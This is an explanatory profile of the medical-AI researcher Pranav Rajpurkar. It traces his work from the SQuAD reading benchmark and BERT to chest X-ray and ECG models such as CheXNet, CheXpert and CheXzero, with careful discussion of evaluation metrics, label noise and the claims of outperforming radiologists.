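# Pranav Rajpurkar: from Stanford computer science to medical AI at Harvard

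## Education, posts and the SQuAD reading test

Pranav Rajpurkar is a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence for medicine, mainly on systems that read medical images. He is an associate professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and a co-founder of the company a2z Radiology AI. He first became known for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading test with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Language researchers used it for several years to compare their systems.

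Rajpurkar's three degrees are all in computer science from Stanford, according to his profile on his department's site at Harvard Medical School. The dates below for his degrees and honours come from his own website.

- 2015: bachelor's degree, with a thesis on AI for autonomous driving
- 2018: master's degree
- 2021: doctorate
- 2022: *Forbes* 30 Under 30 in science; *Nature Medicine*'s list of early-career researchers to watch
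- 2023: *MIT Technology Review*'s Innovators Under 35
- 2024: co-founds a2z Radiology AI
- 2025: associate professor at Harvard

Rajpurkar was an assistant professor at Harvard by autumn 2022, when Pesheva (2022) interviewed him for the medical school's magazine in *5 Questions with a Medical AI Expert*. Some Harvard pages still list this older title.

### An email to Andrew Ng

When Rajpurkar arrived at Stanford, he could build websites but knew very little about machine learning. In his first week he heard Andrew Ng, of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, lecture about helicopters that flew upside down and robots that climbed stairs. In a podcast interview, NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Pranav Rajpurkar on AI and Radiology* (2023), he recalled emailing Ng at the end of that term to offer web programming and ask for a way into AI. Ng told him to apply to the laboratory, and he was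 working there by the winter of his first year. Ng later advised his doctorate with Percy Liang, a Stanford researcher on language, according to *Pranav Rajpurkar*, an instructor profile from Ng's teaching company, DeepLearning.AI.

As an undergraduate, Rajpurkar had a pet project, a site that helped Stanford students find the right classes, and Ng asked him how many people it would affect. Ng used a measure from the Chinese search company Baidu, the "HMU", for hundreds of millions of users, and advised that a problem that could not reach that many people was not a great one to pick. Rajpurkar says this rule partly explains his later choices. By his figures, people worldwide have 2 billion chest X-rays a year, and the United States alone records 200 million electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). The rule's drawback, which Rajpurkar acknowledges, is that it gives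 less common scans lower priority. It also counts everyone who has the test, not only the much smaller number whose care a better reading would change.

Early in his doctorate, Rajpurkar tried computer security, databases, social networks and language processing, and he spent time in five laboratories in the first year. An electrocardiogram project in his second winter turned him towards medicine, and the chest X-ray projects CheXNet and CheXpert followed.

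At Stanford, Rajpurkar founded the AI for Healthcare Bootcamp, which gave students who had taken machine-learning classes a first try at research. He mentored over 100 students there, according to DeepLearning.AI's profile. He now directs a joint Harvard-Stanford version. Near the end of his fourth year as a doctoral student, he wanted to offer a Stanford course on AI in medicine, and Ng asked why he didn't put it on Coursera, the online course platform, for everyone. It became three courses, on diagnosis, prognosis and treatment, and he told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that at one point he was spending 24 hours preparing each minute of video. At Harvard he taught CS 197, which is meant to teach undergraduates in three months what doctoral students usually pick up by trial and error: software engineering, working in a group, reading papers and writing one. The course notes are public. Rajpurkar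 says his courses have reached more than 84,000 people in total.

### How SQuAD came about

SQuAD began as a rotation, a three-month trial project that a new doctoral student does with one adviser, in this case Liang. Rajpurkar had heard a lot of talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2015 that language would be the next big frontier for AI. Search engines could already find pages that contained the answer to a question, but they mostly could not pick out the few words that gave it. Rajpurkar and Liang set out to collect many examples of this second step. The job suited someone with a background in web development because it needed an interface where many strangers could write questions.

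No existing collection of reading questions was both good and large. MCTest had 660 stories with four multiple-choice questions each, too few to train the statistical models of the time. Researchers had also produced 1.4 million questions automatically by deleting names from summaries of news articles for the machine to fill in, but these required less reasoning than people had thought.

To build SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 top-ranked articles of English Wikipedia and cut them into 23,215 paragraphs. They assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to development (checking a model while building it) and 10% to the final test. Because they kept each article whole, no test question is about an article used in training.

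Crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, then spent about four minutes on each paragraph at $9 an hour. They wrote up to five questions and highlighted the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered each one. The interface disabled copy and paste and showed a reminder to use their own words, since a program can answer a question that repeats the passage's wording by matching words. This produced 107,785 questions with answers. The highlighted text is the question's label, meaning the answer used to train or test a program. At least two more workers answered every question in the development and test portions, so each of those questions has three or more labels.

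Every answer had to be a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. A system gets no list of options and must choose among all possible spans, of which a 120-word passage contains 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260. A program can mark the answers by comparing two strings of text, so no person has to judge whether a freely written answer is right. The format also limits the questions, which can't ask for a count, a yes or no, or a conclusion that the passage supports but never states.

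Within that limit, the questions were fairly varied. The team checked 192 by hand and found that 64% differed in grammatical structure from the sentence containing the answer, a third depended on recognizing a synonym, and about 14% required combining several sentences. They judged 6% ambiguous or wrongly answered, which matters later, when systems' scores approach 100.

### Exact match and F1

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers and a scoring rule, and SQuAD has two such rules. Exact match is the percentage of predictions that are identical to one of the labels, leaving aside punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. It treats the prediction and the label as two bags of words and combines two fractions: precision, the share of the predicted words that are in the label, and recall, the share of the label's words that are in the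 prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A copy of the data on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face includes a question about which team represented the American Football Conference at Super Bowl 50. The label is "Denver Broncos". If a system answers "Denver Broncos in 2016", its exact match score is 0. Two of the four predicted words are in the label, so precision is 2/4, and both words of the label are in the prediction, so recall is 2/2. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. When a question has several labels, the script keeps the highest F1, and the final score is the average over all questions.

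The measure does not account for meaning. "Denver" alone also scores 0.67, with precision and recall swapped, though a reader might find one of those answers complete and the other careless. Such oddities matter less over thousands of questions. The same arithmetic also works for tasks that don't involve text. If a program flags chest X-rays for pneumonia, precision is the share of flagged X-rays that show it, and recall is the share of pneumonia cases that the program flags.

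Rajpurkar and colleagues measured a few simple methods and a human on the first version of the test set:

| | Exact match (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Sliding window (word overlap with the question) | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| Logistic regression | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| Human | 77.0 | 86.8 |

The logistic regression, the serious attempt, weighed some 180 million features of each candidate answer, such as which question words appeared near it and how the grammar of the sentence connected them. It found the right sentence 79% of the time, so most of its errors came from choosing the wrong words within the sentence. It did best on dates (72% F1 on the development questions) and worst on verb phrases (31%). Its score fell steadily as the grammar of the question differed more from that of the passage, while human scores stayed level. It reached 92% on the training questions, so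 much of what it had learned applied only to them.

The human score deserves some suspicion because so many later headlines relied on it. The team took the second worker's answer to each question as the "human" prediction and marked it against the others. Most mismatches were over how much text to highlight ("monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough"), not over the answer itself. In *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, Rajpurkar (2017) reported human scores of 82.3 for exact match and 91.2 for F1 on version 1.1, which became the standard version of the dataset. Both scores are based on one paid worker's answer to each question, at a recommended pace of five questions every two minutes, so they are not an upper limit on how well people can read.

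### The leaderboard and BERT

Rajpurkar ran the leaderboard for SQuAD, a public ranking of systems by their benchmark score. Teams submitted programs rather than answers, uploading them to CodaLab, a platform for reproducible experiments, and running them there on the public development questions. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) explains that the organisers then repeated the run with the hidden test questions. Keeping the test set hidden prevented teams from training on it, and having the programs let the organisers rerun them later on new questions.

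Scores rose quickly. Within about four months of the release, a neural network had reached 70.3 F1, closing more than half the gap between the logistic regression and human scores. By April 2017, more than 17 academic and industry teams had entered. That spring, 162 student teams in a Stanford language course spent four weeks on SQuAD. The best team scored 77.5 F1, which would have placed it in the top three on the public leaderboard three months earlier.

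The entry that people remember came from Google. Rajpurkar told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that someone there emailed one night to ask for help testing a new model before a deadline, and that he didn't believe the numbers. He placed this in "2017 or so", but it happened in 2018. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented the model that October, and Stanford University's leaderboard dates the entry to 5 October.

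BERT is a language model that learns in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the Google team hid 15% of the word pieces in a text and trained the model to restore them from the words on both sides. The text came to 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, and no one had to label any of it. In the second stage they trained the same model briefly on SQuAD. BERT turns each word $i$ of the passage into a list of numbers, $T_i$, and for SQuAD the team added only two new lists, $S$ for the start of an answer and $E$ for its end. The probability that the answer starts at word $i$ is

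$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

and the end works the same way. The model's answer is the span from $i$ to $j$ with the highest $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, provided that $j$ does not come before $i$. Compared with 180 million features tied to the task, this is almost nothing, and about 30 minutes of training on one of Google's specialised chips was enough for 91.0 F1 on the development questions.

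Using the words on both sides, not just those to the left, made a large difference. When Devlin and colleagues compared two similar smaller models, it raised the F1 score on the development questions from 77.8 to 87.9.

BERT's best entry combined seven copies of the model, trained first on another question set, and scored 93.2 F1 on the hidden test. Rajpurkar remembered it as first "by quite a large margin". The margin was 1.5 points over nlnet, a Microsoft system that had passed the human F1 only nine days earlier. Still, that was nearly a fifth of the gap between nlnet and a perfect score, and it came from a general method that also set records on ten other language tasks. However, SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so BERT had very likely seen many of the articles in pre-training, though not the questions or the highlighted answers.

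### SQuAD 2.0

By then SQuAD's creators had addressed its main weakness. Every question had an answer somewhere in the passage, so a system could choose the span that looked most related to the question without checking whether the passage answered it. Robin Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that adding a distracting sentence to the passage caused systems with good SQuAD scores to make mistakes.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions to SQuAD that the accompanying passage does not answer. Crowdworkers had to write questions about things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. One passage on American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the treaty. A system that looks for the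 nearest phrase resembling a law's name will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act, but the correct response is to abstain.

Abstaining on a question with no answer scores 1, and any answer scores 0. The systems the team tested estimated the probability that a question had no answer, and abstained when it exceeded a threshold tuned on the development set. The best of them, DocQA with ELMo (an earlier kind of pre-trained word representation), had scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1. Trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0, it scored 66.3, while humans scored 89.5. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because 48.9% of the test questions had no answer. The best system's score was closer to that than to the human score.

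The gap between human and machine scores thus grew from 5.4 points to 23.2, but the two human scores are not quite comparable. For SQuAD 2.0, the team took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. The older score came from single workers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues thought it was probably too low, so the true gap on the old test was probably wider than 5.4 points. The machine's drop of almost 20 points does not depend on how the human scores were measured.

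Unanswerable questions written by people were harder for the best system than those the team generated automatically. On the development set, it scored 67.6 F1 with the human-written questions, 83.0 when the team paired questions with another paragraph from the same article, and 89.6 when the team swapped names, numbers or antonyms by rule. For both people and machines, about half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the decoy that the crowdworker had in mind.

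On the harder test, SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored 83.1 in November 2018, five points above the previous best, by treating "no answer" as one more candidate span. On 20 March 2019, less than a year after the test's release, a system built on BERT by a Chinese university and the company iFLYTEK narrowly passed the human score on both measures. The top entries on Stanford University's two rankings both date from 2021, with 95.7 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 93.2 on SQuAD 2.0. These scores are so high that SQuAD is no longer a useful test of leading models. The original team had found 6% of its sampled questions ambiguous or wrongly answered, and 7 of the 100 "unanswerable" questions it sampled had an answer after all, so part of any further gain would come from matching faulty labels. Rajpurkar had meanwhile taken the format to medicine in January 2019, when he and his colleagues released CheXpert, a large set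 of labelled chest X-rays, with a competition attached.

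## Comparing neural networks with cardiologists and radiologists

The work that led to CheXpert began two years earlier, in the winter of 2017, with a project in Andrew Ng's laboratory to detect abnormal heart rhythms in electrocardiogram recordings as well as experts do. Rajpurkar told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that one of his first steps after joining was to find a textbook on electrocardiograms in the basement of the medical school library and work through it.

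### Heart rhythms from a wearable patch

Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues (2017), in *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 64,121 heart recordings, most of them for training, from 29,163 patients. One of the most popular earlier collections had 47 patients. The recordings came from the Zio patch, a monitor that people wear for up to 14 days. Its single lead records the heart's electrical activity from one angle, while a standard hospital electrocardiogram has twelve leads. Each training recording lasted 30 seconds, and certified technicians marked where each rhythm began and ended. The team chose people with abnormal rhythms so that the rare ones would appear often enough for the network to learn them.

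The network is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters along the signal to detect short patterns, which later layers combine into longer ones. It has 34 layers, and shortcut connections carry the signal past some of them because such a deep network is otherwise hard to train. About once a second it outputs one of 14 labels, which cover 12 abnormal rhythms, the normal "sinus" rhythm and noise.

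For the test, the team collected 336 recordings from 328 other patients. A committee of three cardiologists discussed each recording until they agreed on its labels. Six other cardiologists, each working alone, then labelled every recording. The team compared their labels with the committee's and averaged their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and were also used in SQuAD.

| F1 score | Network | Average cardiologist |
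|---|---|---|
| All rhythms, second by second | 0.776 | 0.719 |
| All rhythms, anywhere in the recording | 0.809 | 0.751 |
| Complete heart block, second by second | 0.843 | 0.701 |
| Mobitz II heart block, second by second | 0.689 | 0.535 |
| Ventricular tachycardia, second by second | 0.506 | 0.566 |

The overall margin is nearly the same in the first two rows, so it doesn't come from disagreements about exactly when a rhythm starts. The network did better than the average cardiologist on both Mobitz II and Wenckebach, two rhythms that look much alike. The Mobitz II result is useful because that rhythm needs immediate attention, while Wenckebach is usually harmless. But whichever way the team counted, cardiologists did better on ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The network also had no label for a heart attack or for ventricular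 fibrillation, and some heart conditions may be impossible to detect from a single lead.

### CheXNet and the four radiologists

After the heart study, Rajpurkar and a colleague emailed every medical faculty member they could find with an interest in machine learning. A few replied, including the radiologists Curtis Langlotz and Matthew Lungren, who had a list of problems, with bone and chest X-rays at the top. Both men became long-term collaborators.

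The chest X-ray project used ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had recently released. The labels came from software that searched the radiologists' written reports for 14 findings. Over a weekend in October 2017, Rajpurkar put together some starter code and made the dataset the first assignment of his Bootcamp. Within two days, the six students had beaten the NIH team's published results.

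Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, described the network that came out of this. It has 121 layers, and its training started from a network that had already learned to classify everyday photographs. The team shrank the X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels. For an image with label $y$ (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) and a predicted probability of pneumonia $p$, training minimises the loss

$$L = -w_+\,y\log p \;-\; w_-\,(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

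where $w_+$ is the share of training images without pneumonia and $w_-$ the share with it. If one image in a hundred has the label, an error on that image counts 99 times as much as an equally large error on a healthy one. Otherwise the network could do well by almost always answering no.

Using such a network requires choosing a threshold above which its probability counts as a "yes". Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity (also called recall), the share of pneumonia cases the network finds, but lowers specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. AUC, or "area under the curve", sums up this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6,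 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

CheXNet's AUC for pneumonia was 0.828 on 420 test images. Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience had labelled these images without any information about the patients. In the first version of the comparison, the team judged each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three. Each radiologist's yes-or-no answers gave a single point of sensitivity and specificity rather than a curve, and all four points fell below the network's curve.

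A revision in December 2017 compared F1 scores instead. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. These scores are lower than those on SQuAD because they measure agreement with other readers, and the four radiologists often disagreed about what was pneumonia. The best radiologist, the only chest specialist of the four, scored 0.442, slightly above the network, according to *Will the computer see you now?*, Gichoya and Borstelmann's account of an online discussion with most of the CheXNet team in January 2018. The discussion also covered a flaw the team had already corrected, which made the scoring in earlier versions of the paper unfair to the radiologists.

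By then the bolder claim had spread. The preprint appeared on 14 November, and Stanford Engineering's *Can an algorithm diagnose pneumonia better than a radiologist?* reported that the algorithm outperformed expert radiologists working alone. Ng tweeted, "Should radiologists be worried about their jobs?" and added that the team could now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists. In his podcast interview, Rajpurkar called it "a very fair question", but he also recalled the argument over whether the data supported the claim. The comparison covered one disease and used the average of four readers, one of whom did better than the network, which is thin evidence for a claim about radiologists in general.

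### The argument over labels

Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist who was then also a doctoral student, had a more basic objection, that some of the NIH images were labelled wrongly. He had looked at the images himself and published his findings in a blog post on 18 December 2017. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reproduces some of his examples in a figure showing X-rays labelled as atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), with red boxes around the wrong labels and orange boxes around the doubtful ones.

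At the January discussion, Oakden-Rayner estimated from several hundred images that the labels matched the X-ray about half the time, and only 30–40% of the time for pneumonia. Another panellist, the deep-learning teacher Jeremy Howard, put the pneumonia figure at 60%. Gichoya and Borstelmann explain that the mismatch arises partly because radiologists write reports to inform other doctors, not to describe everything in the image. A report on an intensive-care patient may say only that the lines and tubes are stable, and the software may then label the X-ray as having no findings. The categories also overlap. Pneumonia, consolidation, infiltration and atelectasis can look alike, and diagnosing pneumonia depends on symptoms such as fever and cough as well as on the image.

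Oakden-Rayner developed the criticism in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). In about 80% of the cases labelled as pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), he found a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it. A network can score well on such data by recognising drains. It would then find patients who have already been treated and could miss those who still need help, and a test drawn from the same data would not reveal the problem. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Study: Public image datasets may have QC issues*, reported his view that the labels' precision was low even after allowing for normal disagreement between radiologists. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* also describes problems with the labels' accuracy and clinical meaning.

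The criticism applies less to CheXNet's comparison with radiologists, which used the radiologists' own labels as the correct answers. CheXNet's other main result, the best published scores on all 14 findings, used the NIH labels for testing as well as training.

Rajpurkar accepted that nobody should evaluate a model with these labels, but he told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that they were still good for training. This is plausible for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over 100,000 images. The argument is weaker for the drains, because that error is always in the same direction and more data would only reinforce it.

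### The blood clots that weren't there

In the same month as the online discussion, Rajpurkar encountered this kind of error in his own work. After the heart and X-ray projects, he and his colleagues had programs that could train a network on a new kind of medical image in a day or two. They trained one on ultrasound scans labelled for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. The network's AUC was 0.95, and Rajpurkar later described his mood as "This medicine stuff is easy".

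The researchers then checked which part of the image the network relied on and found that it was the top right corner, where the ultrasound machine prints details about itself. The scans had come from two kinds of machine, one used for screening, where almost nobody had a clot, and the other used in a setting where patients always had one, so the network only needed to tell the machines apart.

The team cropped out the corner and retrained the network, expecting a lower score, but the AUC was still 0.95. The network now focused on an area near the clot, slightly to its left or right, where the researchers noticed small crosses. They had been working with radiologists and engineers, but not with the sonographers who make the scans. When they went to the hospital to ask, the sonographers explained that they measure every clot they find and mark it with two crosses, so the network had learned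 to find the crosses.

The sonographers also showed Rajpurkar that they could make a clot look like normal tissue, or normal tissue look like a clot, depending on how they took the scan. They told him that radiologists did not do this part of the work. Even with a clean image, the sonographer had already made the main judgement during the scan, so the team had set the network the wrong task. Rajpurkar concluded that he should understand how people and machines produce data before training a model on it. Neither problem showed up in the AUC, which measures how well a model separates the cases in a particular dataset, whatever it uses to separate them.

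### CheXNeXt

Rajpurkar's group answered the doubts about CheXNet with a larger study. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared a new network, CheXNeXt, with nine radiologists on all 14 findings. The radiologists came from three institutions, and three of the nine were still in training. The correct label for each of the 420 images was the majority vote of three other radiologists, all chest specialists.

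The network still learned from the NIH labels, but the team tried to correct them first. They trained a group of networks on the original labels, ran these networks on the training images, and added any findings they detected to the existing labels. The team then trained new networks on the revised labels, and the final system averaged the outputs of ten of them. The revision improved performance on 11 findings and worsened it on three. It could only add findings, so it couldn't remove those that the original labels had wrongly included.

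CheXNeXt did significantly better than the radiologists on one finding and significantly worse on three. The table shows these four findings and two of the other ten.

| AUC | Radiologists | CheXNeXt | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.862 | Network better |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.888 | 0.831 | Radiologists better |
| Emphysema (damaged, overinflated lungs) | 0.911 | 0.704 | Radiologists better |
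| Hiatal hernia (stomach pushed up into the chest) | 0.985 | 0.851 | Radiologists better |
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | None |
| Fibrosis (scarred lungs) | 0.897 | 0.806 | None |

Rajpurkar said in the podcast that the network did just as well as radiologists across all these findings. But radiologists did better on three of them, and he treated the lack of a significant difference on others as equality. The gap on fibrosis was larger than the gap on cardiomegaly, but the estimate was too uncertain for the difference to be statistically significant. The pneumonia data are compatible with the network being either clearly better or clearly worse than the radiologists.

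The emphysema results also bear on the argument over labels. CheXNet had scored 0.937 on emphysema when the NIH labels served as the correct answers, while CheXNeXt scored 0.704 when specialists decided the correct answers. The networks and test images differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, but Oakden-Rayner had singled out the emphysema label as faulty, and one would expect a drop of this size if he was right. His point about drains also appears in one example from the study, where CheXNeXt correctly reported a pneumothorax but the heat map of the areas it relied on was centred on the chest tube.

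Some of the network's apparent advantages came from differences in labeling. It found 75% of masses, while the fully qualified radiologists found 50%, but they had often seen the mass and called it a nodule, the term for a smaller spot. When the team merged the two categories, the network found 72% and the radiologists found 67%.

### From a reading test to a clinic

Studies like these can show that a network agrees with specialists about as often as other radiologists do on the same images. That was not obvious in 2016, and it is a reason to go on to trials. The network also read the 420 X-rays in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took four hours on average.

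However, the radiologists worked under unusual conditions. They had no patient history, no earlier X-rays and no side view, which up to 15% of correct diagnoses require, and they saw the images at about half the usual resolution. They also had to tick every finding, including minor ones that a radiologist might reasonably leave out of a report. The network worked under similar limits, but a doctor who normally uses the missing information may lose more without it. The answers counted as correct were also opinions about the X-rays, and nobody checked those opinions against CT scans or laboratory results.

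The mix of patients also affects how often CheXNeXt's alarms are right. The team chose the 420 images so that each NIH label appeared at least 50 times. At its chosen threshold, CheXNeXt found 75% of masses and correctly cleared 91% of patients without one. About half of its alarms are right if 50 of 420 patients have a mass, but only about 8% are if one in a hundred does. AUC is the same in both situations, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a clinic would face.

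All the images also came from one institution. Rajpurkar said in the interview that companies were having to retrain their products when they took them to new hospitals. Comparing doctors with a machine also doesn't show what happens when doctors see the machine's answer, which later experiments examined. Only a study that follows patients can show whether they fare better.

### CheXpert

Rajpurkar, Langlotz and Lungren concluded that the field needed a large dataset with labels people could trust. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. The team thanked Oakden-Rayner, among others, for their help.

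Software again produced the training labels from written reports, but the Stanford team built its own program, which works in three steps. It first searches the report's summary for phrases from a long list that radiologists had compiled. It then uses rules about grammar to classify each mention of a finding as positive, negative or uncertain. Because "exclude" normally signals a negative, the program checks for "cannot exclude" first, so it marks "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain. Finally, it combines the mentions into one label for each finding, which is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and blank if the report never mentions the finding.

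Two radiologists labelled 1,000 reports by hand to check the program. The program scored an F1 of 0.992 at spotting mentions of pneumonia, compared with 0.660 for the NIH software, and 0.762 at recognising uncertain mentions of pneumothorax, compared with the NIH software's 0.167. This test measures whether the labels match the reports. Oakden-Rayner had complained that labels did not match the images, and reading the text more accurately solves only part of that problem.

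Uncertain labels were too common to discard. For consolidation (air spaces in the lung filled with fluid or other material), they outnumbered positive labels by almost two to one. The team compared five ways of training with them: leave them out of the loss, count them as negative, count them as positive, replace them with a first network's estimates, or make "uncertain" a third possible answer. No method was best for every finding. For atelectasis, counting them as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for counting them as negative. Radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" apparently tend to mean that it is there. For cardiomegaly, making "uncertain" a separate answer worked best, probably because many of the uncertain cases were borderline. On the other three findings the team compared, the choice of method made no significant difference.

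For the final test, eight radiologists read 500 X-ray examinations from the images. The majority vote of five set the correct answer, and the other three competed with the network. The network beat all three on cardiomegaly, oedema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), though not their majority vote. It beat two of them on consolidation and none on atelectasis. In CheXNeXt, by contrast, the network had been ahead of radiologists on atelectasis and behind on cardiomegaly. The CheXpert team did not test whether its differences were statistically significant, so chance may explain some of this. Even so, whether AI beats radiologists at a given finding seems to depend a good deal on which radiologists, images and labels a study uses.

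CheXpert also offers the best evidence for Rajpurkar's position on noisy labels. The team scored the labels from the reports against the five radiologists' vote. On four of the five findings, the network did at least as well as the labels, even when the team counted every uncertain label as correct. A network can therefore be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

A public competition used the same five findings as its tasks, as Ridley reported at the time in *Stanford launches huge dataset of chest x-rays for AI*. Rajpurkar wanted to follow other groups' progress until models had clearly outperformed the Stanford radiologists. A group from MIT and Harvard that was preparing its own chest X-ray collection tried the labelling program, found that it worked much better than the NIH software, and used it for their release. Its developers had spent months listing the ways doctors refer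 to each finding, including abbreviations and misspellings, and adding another 14 findings would have taken several more months. At Harvard, Rajpurkar's laboratory avoided this work with CheXzero, a model that learns directly from radiology reports.

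## The Harvard laboratory and its research

That laboratory belongs to the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School. In late 2026 it has three research programmes, named Reason, Test and Assist, and the Rajpurkar Lab gives each an ambitious goal:

- Reason: AI that predicts each patient's future from every scan and record, so that clinicians can act before a disease appears.
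- Test: a simulator of an entire hospital, with every department and bed, where developers can try out an AI system before it meets a patient.
- Assist: a portable robot assistant for any operating table, and robotic imaging that brings expert scans to patients wherever they are. The clinician stays in control.

The published work is much narrower. The study closest to the first goal, from April 2026, used routine head CT scans of emergency patients to predict heart and blood-vessel disease. According to Rajpurkar Lab's *News*, adding information from the scans raised the C-index from 0.75 to 0.82. The C-index, which is similar to AUC, is the chance that, of two patients, the one who falls ill sooner has the higher predicted risk.

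The US National Institutes of Health, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have supported the research, according to the Rajpurkar Lab. Microsoft and Google also develop medical models that the laboratory compares with its own. The Biswas Family Foundation, in partnership with the Milken Institute, funds a data project called MAIDA, which ran the newborn study described below.

Several people who led the laboratory's main projects have left. Rajpurkar Lab's *Team* lists Hong-Yu Zhou, who led work on the image model MedVersa, as an assistant professor at Tsinghua University. Luyang Luo, who led the hospital simulator proposal, is an assistant professor at Yale, and Shreya Johri, who led the conversation test CRAFT-MD, is a postdoctoral researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. Other former members have gone to the University of Michigan, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Stanford, Google, OpenAI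 and the trading firm D. E. Shaw.

### CheXzero

In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) trained a network, CheXzero, directly on radiologists' reports, so they needed no labelling program like CheXpert's. They used 377,110 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection that includes the original reports.

CheXzero has two parts. One turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the summary section of a report. The team trained them on batches of 64 X-rays and their reports. Training makes the two lists similar for each of the 64 matching pairs and dissimilar for the 64 × 63 = 4,032 mismatched ones. To do this well, the network has to connect phrases such as "pleural effusion" with the way fluid looks on an image. The team started from CLIP, an OpenAI model that had already learned to match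 everyday pictures with captions.

To test for a disease, the team gives the network an X-ray and two opposite statements, such as "consolidation" and "no consolidation". The network scores how well each one matches the image. If $s_+$ is the score for the positive statement and $s_-$ the score for the negative one, the probability of disease is

$$p = \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + e^{s_-}}$$

With invented scores of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. BERT uses the same kind of formula to choose the first word of an answer, but it compares all the words of the passage, so a higher probability for one word leaves less for the others. That wouldn't suit diseases, because a patient can have several at once, so each disease is compared only with its own absence.

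On the 500 CheXpert test examinations, CheXzero's average AUC over the five competition findings was 0.889, while the best model trained on labels reached 0.931. Its average F1 was 0.606, compared with 0.619 for three radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. CheXzero scored higher than the radiologists on cardiomegaly and lower on atelectasis, as CheXpert's own network had.

The method needs only a new pair of statements to answer a new question. Tiu and colleagues tested it for 57 findings on 39,053 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection not used to train the network. No one had labelled training images for any of these findings. The AUC was at least 0.9 for six findings and at least 0.7 for 38, but for the remaining third it was below 0.7, which is too low for clinical use.

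The team still needed some labelled X-rays to choose the best versions of the network and set the threshold for each disease, so the method reduces the need for labels only during training. The network also depends on the vocabulary radiologists use. If their reports describe a partly collapsed lung without using the word "atelectasis", the network may not answer a question about atelectasis correctly.

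### From one model per finding to one model for many tasks

CheXzero could take new questions, but it could only classify images. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Rajpurkar and several colleagues, including the cardiologist Eric Topol, proposed a single model with broader abilities, which they called generalist medical AI. Users would be able to give it a new task in ordinary words, without retraining it. It would take in and produce different kinds of data, such as scans, blood results and text, and have enough medical knowledge to reason about unfamiliar cases and explain its answers.

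Harvard Medical School's *Can Jack-Of-All-Trades AI Reshape Medicine?* contrasts this with the "narrow specialists" that make up most medical AI, such as programs that only look for breast cancer on mammograms. Rajpurkar likened the new kind of model to a general physician, who combines many sorts of evidence and works in many settings. The proposal was a research plan and did not include a working system. It also acknowledged that flexibility makes such a model harder to test, because developers can test a pneumonia detector on pneumonia but can't test in advance every task a user might invent.

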